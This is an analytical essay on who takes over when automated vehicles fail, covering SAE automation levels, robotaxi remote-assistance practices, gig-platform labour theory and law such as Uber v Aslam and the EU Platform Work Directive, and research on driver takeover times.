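# Automated vehicles, gig-platform workers and the accountability gap in human fallback

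## Who takes over when an automated vehicle cannot continue

In 2024, Waymo published a video of one of its driverless taxis stopping and sending a request for help. A remote worker suggested a path, but the car stayed where it was because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to ride into that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the worker proposed that it rejoin the road, and it drove on. Waymo described the episode again in February 2026, after Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. His office published the replies as one file, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

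Automated vehicles are cars and trucks whose software does some or all of the driving. They are now ordinary traffic in parts of the United States. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had 13 operating areas that month (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The software still cannot handle some situations. Also in November, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and held up traffic until the company paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

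When an automated vehicle cannot continue, whatever takes over is the fallback. This is often a person: a car owner, a ride-hail driver, an employee in an operations centre, or someone sent to the vehicle. Whether that person can do the job, and who is accountable if they cannot, depends on the engineering, the law and how the person is employed.

### What each level expects of a human

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard known to engineers as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Arguments about fallback mostly concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

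An SAE level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can run at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. The level also reflects the role the designers gave the human, even if the human performs it badly. In SAE's own example, someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This approach makes sense for classifying machines, but it becomes awkward when people use the same categories to assign blame.

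At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road and the software and immediately corrects any mistakes. This is driver assistance, and the human remains the driver throughout. Level 3 is the lowest level at which SAE calls the software an automated driving system. The software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the human may stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system must also be able to reach a safe stop without human help, and anyone on board is a passenger, even in the driver's seat.

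SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, and a Level 3 system may be able to drive without reliably being able to perform the fallback. If a traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene it cannot get round, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. Some emergencies come without a request. If a tyre bursts, SAE expects the person to feel the car pull to one side and act. If nobody responds, a Level 3 car may still stop itself, perhaps in its own lane, but its makers do not have to guarantee a better stop than that.

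A failed trip should end in a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed and where, a Level 4 vehicle may satisfy this definition by driving back to its depot, pulling off the road, or stopping in its current path. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has long worked on these definitions, objected in an essay for Stanford CIS (2022) that this is close to circular, because if the condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, any system that can stop achieves it. He wants the minimum to be a stop outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Without such a minimum, people can still dispute whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane is Level 4 at all.

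The current definition has no such floor. SAE International lists the April 2021 text in its catalogue, draft rules from the California DMV use that edition to define automated driving, and a mid-2026 proposal for United Nations guidance, indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, also cites it. The name may change, though. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after a power cut in December 2025, Smith expected SAE to switch to "mitigated risk condition". The first global regulations for automated driving already use that term. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

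"Mitigated" is a more accurate word for a car stopped in traffic, but the car still has to be moved. Draft guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, still counts stopping in lane as a possible end state. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, points out that the text does not define an unsafe place to stop and does not require a report when a vehicle stops in one. The UN rules are stricter than SAE's Level 3 when a feature relies on a "fallback user" who does not respond. The vehicle must then bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vehicle-security firm AUTOCRYPT.

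### Five people who may have to step in

The supervising driver of a car with Level 2 assistance sits at the wheel, sees the road directly and can brake or steer at any moment. This person may be a private motorist or a ride-hail driver, who is at work but usually has no employer.

Ride-hail platforms such as Uber and Lyft generally class their drivers as self-employed ("independent contractors" in the US). This classification treats the driver as a small business that gets customers through the platform's app, although the platform usually sets the fare and can close the driver's account. The driver provides the car, pays for fuel and repairs, and usually earns nothing while waiting for a trip. Minimum wages, overtime and sick pay mostly do not apply unless a court or a special law extends them. The UK Supreme Court extended some of these protections in 2021, when it held that Uber drivers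 were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed. Classification also affects liability after a crash, because a firm is ordinarily liable for an employee's negligence on the job but not for an independent contractor's.

A safety driver also sits at the wheel, with the same view and controls, but is paid to watch an automated system that is still being tested. Some safety drivers work for the developer and some for a contractor. Waymo counts the "professional drivers who validate our technology" among the jobs it creates through its operations partners. Interiano told Markey that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has retrained vehicle operators from its own workforce as remote assistants.

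Remote assistants advise vehicles that have no driver aboard. They cannot steer or brake, and the software still does all the driving and may reject their advice. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Companies show assistants different things. Zoox gives them the system's sensor view and intended actions, while Motional gives them the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.

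Aurora and Tesla employ their assistants directly, in the United States. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, where vendors oversee them under Waymo's supervision. Waymo's specialist American team handles collisions and other serious events. All seven companies declined to disclose how often assistants step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so outsiders don't know how much the vehicles depend on this help. Waymo argues that the raw count would mislead because its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, which is a good reason to publish both the total number of requests and the number resolved this way. In a set of slides, the safety engineer Koopman (2026) describes remote assistants as the industry's plan for edge cases, which would make how often they step in a basic fact about the product.

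A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, and under SAE's definition has authority to overrule the software. Tesla allows this as a last resort. According to its reply to Markey, one of its own employees may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo maintains that it has no remote drivers, but it has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, it had never used the tool outside training. It is hard to say whether using it would count as remote driving under SAE's definition. The UN text is little help because it refers to things "remote" 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to an April 2026 proposal indexed by GlobalAutoRegs.

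A field worker is the last resort, sent when nobody has managed to move the car remotely. Motional may send support staff who are already nearby, and Waymo's specialist team arranges towing. Depending on the company, the worker may be an employee, a contractor's mechanic, a tow-truck driver or a gig worker paid for that one task. Field workers can see the whole street, which remote staff watching through cameras cannot, and can often drive or tow the car away, but they arrive after the harm or the traffic jam has begun. Police officers and firefighters also do some of this work, and Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies.

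### What a human fallback needs in order to work

Under SAE's definitions, a Level 3 system relies on a human who is available, receptive and "properly qualified", and who has several seconds to respond. A remote driver also needs authority over the software. Any human fallback therefore has to meet five conditions: presence, awareness, time, skill and authority. A surplus of one does not make up for the lack of another, so an alert, licensed driver with half a second to react cannot serve as a fallback.

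Employing remote assistants does not guarantee that one is available when a car needs help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, though not every car is on the road at once. This ratio can work well as long as requests arrive separately. If many cars need help at the same time, an assistant who is helping one is unavailable to the others.

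SAE distinguishes monitoring, which Level 2 requires continuously, from receptivity, which is all Level 3 requires. Receptivity is like noticing a telephone ring without having watched the telephone. A remote assistant, by contrast, has to judge each scene without having followed what led up to it. Waymo's assistants do not follow particular cars; they take a request, answer it within seconds and return to a common pool. Remote assistants also work from slightly delayed images. Motional told Markey's staff that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from vehicle to assistant.

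Fatigue reduces awareness in all these jobs, but working conditions differ considerably. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora runs 12-hour shifts with breaks and a procedure for reporting fatigue. Self-employed ride-hail drivers can rest whenever they like, but they aren't paid for that time.

A Level 2 driver may get no time at all. In SAE's example, a camera fails, the steering assistance switches itself off, and the driver must steer immediately. Level 3 drivers are supposed to get "several seconds", but that is imprecise, and experiments have to determine how long people need. Remote driving is sensitive to much smaller delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. A remotely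 assisted car's software is supposed to keep it safe while it waits for an answer, so a slow answer should delay other road users before it endangers anyone.

Senator Markey's office and Waymo disagree most plainly about skill. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, and Markey's staff argue that anyone who influences a car on American roads should hold an American one. Waymo replies that these workers never drive and that it trains them in local road rules. Both positions are too general. An assistant who checks whether a cabin is clean needs no driving licence, but one who must say whether a traffic rule applies needs to know that rule, and a test on it would be better evidence of that knowledge than a licence from either country.

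The roles differ most in how much authority each person has over the vehicle. A supervising driver can overrule the software instantly. A remote assistant can have a clear view of a developing accident but cannot brake, and Waymo says it did not design remote assistance for avoiding collisions. The software can refuse an assistant's advice, which protects the public from a careless assistant but can also prevent a careful one from moving a car that is blocking the road.

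### Two ways for accountability to fail

When a fallback fails, responsibility can fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the human at the controls takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers, even if that human had little control over what happened. Supervising drivers and safety drivers are the most exposed, because they sit at the wheel with a standing duty to intervene. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, sees a similar danger at higher levels of automation. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it urged regulators not to transfer responsibility to the user while the system is driving.

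It is also possible that nobody answers for the vehicle. A Level 4 taxi has no driver on board. Its remote assistants are by definition not driving, and the companies told Markey that the software keeps the whole driving task. Software cannot pay a fine or talk to a police officer. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that a woman called the police after spending 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymo cars at a junction, and the police had no driver to speak to. SAE's J3016 lists acting as the "responsible agent" towards police and other authorities among the jobs of running a driverless fleet. But the document is voluntary and only describes roles, so it cannot oblige any company to fill this one.

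## Guy Standing and Jeremias Prassl on how platforms move risk onto workers

Ride-hail companies disclaimed responsibility for journeys long before any of them offered driverless rides. Uber's American terms once required customers to acknowledge, in capital letters, that the company did not provide transportation. In *Uber, TaskRabbit, & Co*, Prassl and Risak compared that clause with what Uber did and concluded that Uber differed little from a traditional employer. Even so, the clause meant that the driver was the one providing the transportation and had to meet the costs.

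Guy Standing, an economist at SOAS in London, has described how this arrangement affects drivers. Jeremias Prassl, an Oxford lawyer who now publishes as Jeremias Adams-Prassl, asks who should owe them an employer's duties. Their main texts date from 2011 to 2018, before driverless taxis were a sizeable business, so applying their arguments to robotaxis takes some extra reasoning.

### The precariat and the tasker

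Standing set out his theory in 2011 in *The Precariat*, whose title joins "precarious" to "proletariat". Standing uses the word for people who lack seven kinds of security that unions and social-democratic parties pursued for industrial workers after the Second World War: enough jobs, protection against arbitrary dismissal, a role with prospects for advancement, safety at work, the chance to gain and use skills, a stable income and a collective voice.

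Low pay alone does not put someone in the precariat, because a badly paid worker may be building a career. Someone with a secure contract can still belong to it. Standing's example is France Telecom, where two-thirds of the 66,000 employees had guaranteed employment but managers made them change offices and jobs every few years. Thirty employees killed themselves between 2008 and 2010, and he reports that stress from the moves was the main cause. By this reasoning, a safety driver on a permanent contract could still be insecure, because the developer hopes eventually to do without the driver.

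Standing later reorganised his definition of the precariat in a chapter of Cooper's *Changing Work*, a 2016 Fabian Society collection. He describes a group with unstable work and no occupational story to tell about it. The group depends almost entirely on money wages, without the pensions and sick pay that salaried staff receive. It is also losing rights, which makes its members "supplicants" who must ask people in authority for favours. A driver who emails a platform to ask why it has closed her account fits that description.

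Standing's essay *Taskers* (2015, republished by ZNetwork) uses the word "tasker" for drivers and couriers, people who bid against each other for online piecework, and workers on zero-hours contracts. He does not consider the drivers employees, because nobody supervises them directly, they own the main equipment and in principle they choose their hours. But he does not consider them self-employed either, because they depend on the platform for access to customers. He wants new regulations and labour statistics for them.

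The argument about risk starts from who owns the car. An industrial firm owned its machines, paid for their upkeep and lost money when they stood idle. A ride-hail platform owns the app, while the driver supplies the car and bears those costs. Standing puts the platform's cut at about 20 per cent of each transaction in *A Revolt Is Coming for Cloud Labor* (2015), and at 20 to 30 per cent in his World Economic Forum article, *The precariat, populism and robots* (2016). He calls this income rent, meaning money received for controlling access to an asset and not for producing anything.

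As the car's owner, the driver pays for repairs and bears its depreciation, which Standing thinks many people fail to notice. Some drivers take out too little insurance. The driver is also not paid for the time between jobs, which Standing counts as "work-for-labour", the unpaid activity a person must do to get paid work, such as waiting, retraining and looking for tasks. The driver also bears the risk that there may be no demand. In his February essay, Standing wrote that taskers bear "all the risks", including accidents and stress-related illness. By October he had changed this to "most of the risks", which is more accurate because platforms insure against some of the risks of a trip.

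I̶n̶ the word "rent" Standing runs two things together.

A commission partly pays for matching drivers with passengers, a real service that shortens everyone's wait. Rent, in Standing's sense, is only what a platform can charge beyond that because drivers and passengers have no better alternative. Uber did not report an annual operating profit until 2023, which is odd for a company that only collects rent. But the losses may have bought the market position that lets it collect rent later. Prassl and Risak describe Uber entering cities with fairly generous rates, then cutting fares and raising its commission.

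### Prassl on who counts as the employer

The title of Prassl's 2018 book, *Humans as a Service*, adapts a remark by Jeff Bezos of Amazon. In a 2006 talk, quoted by Václav Janeček in Oxford Law Blogs' *A Book Review*, Bezos described Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, as "people as a service". Prassl objects that this language treats labour as a feature of the software. His thesis, quoted in the Law Gazette's *Humans as a Service*, is that "labour is central" to platform businesses, because they could not deliver any rides or tasks without large pools of available workers.

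Prassl and Risak explain why a platform would want to control workers without employing them. Firms traditionally hired staff because directing an employee was cheaper than finding and checking a new contractor for each job, but they also had to pay those staff during quiet periods. A platform can avoid that cost if enough workers are always logged on and customer ratings, rather than a supervisor, keep standards up. Passengers score the driver after each trip, and the company sets the acceptable score and removes drivers who fall below it.

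Standing and Prassl's details on Uber date from around 2015 and come mostly from drivers' accounts and the company's help pages. Drivers risked losing access to the platform if their average rating fell below 4.6 out of 5. They had to accept about 80 per cent of the requests they received, usually without knowing the destination. Drivers who move to a rival platform also lose the benefit of a good rating. In an interview with Krisztian Simon for the *Green European Journal*, Prassl said that the algorithm "can easily become your new boss". Researchers now call this algorithmic management.

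Courts usually begin by asking whether the worker is an employee. Prassl prefers to ask who acts as the employer, and he draws five functions from the case law:

- starting and ending the working relationship
- receiving the labour and what it produces
- providing work and pay
- managing the business internally, including how people do the work
- dealing with the outside market, with its chance of profit and risk of loss

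Prassl defines an employer as the "entity, or combination of entities, playing a decisive role" in these functions. Prassl and Risak find that Uber performs all five. It vets and removes drivers, collects the fare, pays the driver after deducting commission, directs the route and sets the price. Drivers can earn more by driving longer, but Prassl and Risak don't regard this as running a business, since an employee on hourly pay can do the same.

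The definition is more useful where several parties share control, because it assigns each duty to whoever made the relevant decision. Their example is a cleaner who finds work through TaskRabbit, a platform for household jobs. If the platform sets a price for a flat that turns out to be too big to clean in the time allowed, the platform should be responsible for any shortfall below the minimum wage. If the customer insists on harsh chemicals, the customer should be responsible for the health risk. An experienced programmer who sets her own high rates through a platform would have no minimum-wage claim against anyone, but could still hold the platform responsible if its rating system discriminated against women.

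I think this is the part of Prassl's work that applies best to automated vehicles, where a developer may write the procedures, a vendor may hire the staff and a separate app may send someone to the car.

### What one ride costs, and who pays

In a hypothetical example, a driver waits 20 minutes for a 20-minute trip with a £20 fare. The platform takes a 25 per cent commission, or £5, and the driver gets £15. That is £45 an hour if only the trip is counted, but £22.50 an hour if the wait is included. The driver still has to cover fuel, repairs, insurance and the car's depreciation out of that £15.

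The comparison below uses a taxi firm that owns its cars and employs its drivers. Many taxi drivers instead rent a cab by the shift and keep the fares, an arrangement that put the risk of a quiet night on drivers well before Uber existed.

| Cost or risk | Taxi firm with employed drivers | Ride-hail platform | Robotaxi operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The firm buys and maintains it | The driver buys or rents it, and pays for fuel and repairs | The operator or a fleet partner pays |
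| Waiting time | The firm pays wages | The driver waits unpaid, unless the law counts the time | The operator has an idle car, and pays any staff on shift |
| Insurance | The firm buys it | The driver and platform split it, depending on the place and the stage of the trip | The operator or its partner buys it |
| Injury to a worker | The firm's compulsory cover usually pays | The driver bears much of it, sometimes with limited cover from the platform | There is no driver to injure, but a field worker's cover depends on the contract |
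| Blame for a crash | The driver answers for bad driving, and the firm is usually liable too | The driver comes first, and the platform can deny being the employer | Victims can sue the companies, but police may have no driver to charge |

Standing's account needs the most correction on insurance. Many American states require platforms to provide substantial liability cover once a driver accepts a trip, but much less while the driver waits for one. This cover protects injured passengers and pedestrians better than it protects the income of a driver who is off work for a month.

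A robotaxi operator takes back most of these costs from workers. Ursula Huws noted this shift as early as 2016, in The Conversation's *Driverless Uber cars are coming to disrupt the sharing economy*, writing that Uber had relied on its drivers to invest but was now putting its own money into driverless cars. Standing's description of a platform that owns no cars therefore doesn't fit a company with its own robotaxi fleet. His analysis can still apply to peripheral work, where the company needs a person only occasionally and would prefer not to pay for the time in between.

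### Automation in their own words

In his book *The Precariat*, Standing attributes the spread of insecure work to governments and companies pursuing labour-market flexibility, and says outright that technology did not determine it. In his World Economic Forum article, he calls the evidence for mass unemployment through automation "mixed". He is more concerned that new technology increases inequality and insecurity, and he recommends a basic income partly as a precaution. He also welcomes machines taking over onerous labour. By 2018 he was giving automation more weight. In an essay also titled *The Precariat*, Standing (2018) lists its rise among the changes that had remade the global economy since 1980.

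He comes closest to discussing human fallback in his chapter for Cooper, where he argues that digital technology is the first in history to generate more work while disrupting paid labour. He points to a growing literature on "heteromation", the extra work that electronics create for people, but does not mention driverless cars. Another chapter in the collection, by the businessman Simon Franks, mentions a self-driving Uber on the streets of Pittsburgh in May 2016.

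Prassl told Simon that he does not believe in technological determinism, and that automation creates jobs as well as destroying them. He cited "Polanyi's paradox", the economist David Autor's name for the difficulty of automating tasks that people do without being able to state the rules. One of his examples was a delivery cyclist dodging pedestrians who step into the road. He did not discuss driverless cars in the interview, but robotaxis now deal with jaywalkers every day, which weakens the example. The paradox has held up better for odd physical jobs around the vehicle, such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

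The claim that automation leaves workers supervising systems they cannot control extends Standing's and Prassl's work. Neither makes it in these texts, and it needs its own evidence about what people can do when software fails. When a ride-hail driver uses driver assistance, the platform controls pay and ratings, while the carmaker controls the software. Prassl's five functions can identify the platform as an employer, but they do not cover a carmaker that neither hires nor pays the driver. Standing's list of risks includes accidents but not blame for a machine's mistakes, which Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" describes.

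### Flexibility, and whether the precariat is a class

Many drivers like choosing their hours. Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, tried to measure how much this is worth by using Uber's records of hourly earnings to estimate the lowest pay at which drivers would work at different times. That figure changes from hour to hour. A parent might drive for £10 an hour in mid-morning but want £40 to miss the school run, so a fixed shift covering both would be a bad deal. The study found that drivers' surplus, meaning what they earned above the lowest pay they would have accepted, was more than twice what it would be under less flexible arrangements. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but the result is plausible for people who chose this kind of work.

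The study does not show that drivers would lose by gaining employment rights, because it compares free choice of hours with more rigid schedules, and the law can grant a minimum wage without imposing a schedule. Prassl replies that flexibility "can also become insecurity" when a driver logs on and finds no customers. Evidence from other workers supports distinguishing flexibility from insecurity. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and hours. Most would not give up pay to set their own schedule, but the average applicant would give up about a fifth of their pay to avoid an employer setting their hours at short notice.

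A harder version of the objection is that platforms that must pay for waiting time have a reason to limit how many people wait. After New York City introduced a pay formula that accounted for drivers' idle time, Uber and Lyft began locking some drivers out of their apps when demand was low. A guaranteed wage can therefore reduce drivers' freedom to log on, and I don't think either Standing or Prassl gives this enough weight.

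Standing's critics on the left object instead to his treating the precariat as a separate class. Jan Breman, a sociologist of labour in India and Indonesia, argued in *A Bogus Concept?* (2013) that insecure work had long been normal in much of the world, and that separating the precariat from other workers would divide people with common interests. Erik Olin Wright, in *Is the Precariat a Class?* (2016), asked whether the precariat and other workers would want different economic rules. He thought they would mostly want the same ones, which by his test makes the precariat part of the working class.

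Standing had already called the precariat a "class-in-the-making" in 2011, so he never claimed that it was fully formed. In the chapter for Cooper, he replies to critics who see nothing new in today's labour market. He says the precariat is the first mass class whose members are typically educated above the level of work they can expect to get. That is a reason to expect frustration, but it doesn't show that their interests differ from a factory worker's. The category's breadth is also a problem when the subject is vehicles. Standing includes stressed paralegals and insecure academics, whose mistakes are unlikely to kill a pedestrian, while a driver's exposure to risk comes from the task as well as the contract.

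The size of the group is uncertain too. In 2015 Standing repeated a forecast that one in three labour transactions would take place online within a decade. Prassl told Simon a few years later that gig work made up perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of the labour market. The first figure is a share of transactions and the second a share of workers, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how far the change has gone.

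Janeček raises a similar doubt about Prassl's evidence. Prassl writes that only slightly over half of registered Uber drivers remain active after a year, a figure Janeček traced to American drivers who made their first trip in the first half of 2013. Janeček also asks why employment law should be the main remedy when tax, consumer or competition law might deal with particular problems directly. Prassl answers that employment law is the most efficient way to make a business bear its own costs. That is convincing for unpaid waiting, but compulsory insurance would compensate a pedestrian injured by a car more quickly and would not depend on anyone's employment status.

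### Uber v Aslam

Uber's litigation in the British courts was a good test of Prassl's approach. In *Are Uber, Mechanical Turk, and other ‘Crowdwork’ Platforms Employers?* (2017), a post for Oxford Law Blogs, he wrote that there was "little doubt" Uber should count as its drivers' employer. An employment tribunal had just ruled that the drivers were "workers". Uber lost all three of its appeals, the last in a unanimous Supreme Court judgment, *Uber BV v Aslam*, in February 2021.

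Uber argued that it was only a booking agent and that each driver contracted directly with the passenger. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, did not treat the written contract as the starting point. He reasoned that Parliament had passed these protections for people with little power to negotiate, and that a company could defeat them if it could decide who qualified through the contracts it wrote. He relied on five facts. Uber set the fares and dictated the contract terms. It logged drivers off as a penalty for declining too many requests. It controlled how they provided the service, partly through ratings, and it kept them from building any relationship with passengers beyond the trip.

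These facts overlap heavily with Prassl's functions, although the court was applying the statutory test for a worker and did not adopt his definition of an employer. It also held that drivers were working whenever they were logged on in the licensed area and willing to accept trips. In the £20 example, the minimum wage would therefore cover all 40 minutes. A month later Uber announced that it would pay the minimum wage only after a driver accepted a trip, which halves the protected time in that example. The judgment had left some uncertainty about drivers who wait on several apps at once.

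Worker status brings a minimum wage and paid holiday but not protection against unfair dismissal. It may not help crash victims either. Prassl's post predicted that customers could bring accident claims against "the employing platform", but in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) the Supreme Court had declined to tie an employer's liability for other people's wrongs to the statutory definition of a worker. A victim who wants to hold the platform liable for a worker's wrongs must therefore argue that separately.

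Contracts can also defeat a claim if they change what people actually do. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Deliveroo's couriers had no employment relationship for trade-union rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The couriers were free to send someone else in their place, and the lower courts had found that freedom genuine.

### The EU directive on platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a legal presumption that a person working through a platform is an employee where the facts show direction and control. To rebut this, the platform must prove that the person is not an employee. The European Commission's original proposal listed five signs of control, any two of which would trigger the presumption. The final text leaves the test to national law and practice, read with the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, so similar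 drivers may be classified differently in different countries.

Its rules on software also apply to self-employed people. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. A worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must normally reply within two weeks. These requirements resemble the skill and authority that a human fallback needs in a vehicle, but they concern decisions about the worker and give a driver no new power over the software steering her car.

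The directive also requires governments to ensure that workers supplied through an intermediary have the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly. Governments may do this by making both the platform and the intermediary liable. This rule comes close to Prassl's idea that several businesses can share an employer's duties, but it applies only to platforms that meet the directive's definition.

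Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Some already had presumptions of their own. Spain introduced one in 2021 that covered delivery riders but not ride-hail drivers, and broader versions took effect in Belgium and Portugal in 2023. These laws predate the directive and do not by themselves meet all its requirements. If a government misses the deadline, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. She must rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. For contracts already running on 2 December, the new presumption covers only the period from that date.

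### Remote assistants and people who rescue cars

A presumption of employment does little for a remote assistant whom a robotaxi company already employs directly. This directive also covers only work performed in the EU, which excludes assistants who work for a vendor in the Philippines. Waymo's current assistants work in the Philippines and the United States, so the directive would not cover them even if Waymo opened a service in Paris.

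The difficult case is an assistant in, say, Poland who works for a subcontractor. The intermediary rules would protect this person only if the robotaxi company were itself a "digital labour platform". The definition requires that organising people's work be a "necessary and essential" component of the service, and it excludes services whose main purpose is to exploit or share assets. A robotaxi company could argue that software does the driving and that its business is making money from cars. That argument would be harder to defend if the company had also told a safety regulator that the cars cannot operate without remote staff. Courts have not settled this, and I expect the company to win wherever assistants handle only rare problems.

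Gig workers sent to a stranded vehicle are easier to classify. If a delivery app in the EU offers the task, sets the fee and tracks the worker, the app is probably a digital labour platform and the robotaxi company is its customer. The presumption would then apply to the app if it had enough control over the worker. Prassl's approach would go further. A robotaxi company that told the worker how to approach a car in live traffic would be responsible for the danger, like the customer who insisted on harsh chemicals.

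Most of this work takes place in the United States, where neither *Aslam* nor the directive applies. In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 22, which treats app-based drivers and couriers as contractors if the platform meets certain conditions. It guarantees minimum pay for time spent on a job, but not for time spent waiting, and requires some accident insurance. But it was written for rides and deliveries, and closing the door of an empty robotaxi is arguably neither. If it is neither, California's ordinary test would apply, which presumes that a worker is an employee until the hiring business proves otherwise.

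## What experiments show about people taking over from automation

Psychologists were studying whether people can take over from automation in chemical plants and cockpits long before automated cars were sold. Much of their work builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants.

Bainbridge noticed that designers who distrust human operators still leave them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators get little practice because the software handles the routine work, but they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant is harder to control than usual. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn the least from ordinary shifts.

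Her paper argues from other people's research, not a new experiment, and roads differ from chemical plants. Plant operators often have minutes to work out what has happened, while drivers may have a second or two. But most people who use driver assistance today learned to drive without it and still sometimes drive manually, so they have probably lost less skill than a full-time monitor would.

### Why good drivers can be poor supervisors

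People find it hard to keep watching something when very little happens. Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, in which volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", which is too strong, because Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the jumps. This loss of vigilance is the usual explanation for crashes like the one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber safety driver was looking away from the road. For cars, however, the evidence is less clear. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on whether partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload.

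Overtrust is a separate problem, because a driver can be alert and still expect the software to work. That expectation is correct on most trips, and each uneventful trip reinforces it, so it is hard to train people out of it. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user of driver assistance described forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone. The car beeped and then switched the assistance off.

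Someone who has stopped following events also loses situation awareness, the knowledge of what is nearby and what it is likely to do next. This knowledge takes time to rebuild, even if an alarm restores attention at once. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone can see a braking lorry immediately, but may not know about a motorcycle that moved into the blind spot ten seconds earlier.

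Skill declines more slowly. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored the process for months may start to behave like the novice. She also worried that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which the next generation wouldn't have. An afternoon's experiment with licensed drivers can't measure this, so takeover research provides much more evidence about attention and trust than about lost skill.

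### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known estimate of how quickly drivers take over. It pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and measured the time from an alert, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies' 520 group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

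When conditions were compared within the same studies, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29. People were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first. They responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although only a handful of studies made that comparison. Age had no consistent effect.

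Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget (more time before the car reached the obstacle or the limit of what its software could handle). Takeover time therefore depends partly on motivation, and a driver who responds slowly in a calm situation might have been able to respond faster. A fast response in an emergency also doesn't show that the driver understood what was happening.

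Ordinary drivers probably take longer than the 2.72-second average. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and experiments make takeovers unnaturally frequent. In a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant handled nine takeovers, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. A commuter with a Level 3 car might go weeks without a request. If practice saves a second in the laboratory, a driver who gets a first request after a month without one is likely to take longer than the published averages.

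Later reviews have made the average look less useful. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a takeover time that suits all situations. It calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from an earlier paper's data on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Many of the people taking over were presumably trained test drivers who expected trouble, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly a motorist reading the news would respond.

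*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times with harsher braking and steering and with moderately more crashes, so a faster takeover is not necessarily a safer one. Haste may cause some of those crashes, but a dangerous situation can also produce both a fast reaction and a crash. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones when other traffic was present, while the 51-study analysis found the opposite on both counts. Regulators should be wary of building either analysis's percentages into a standard.

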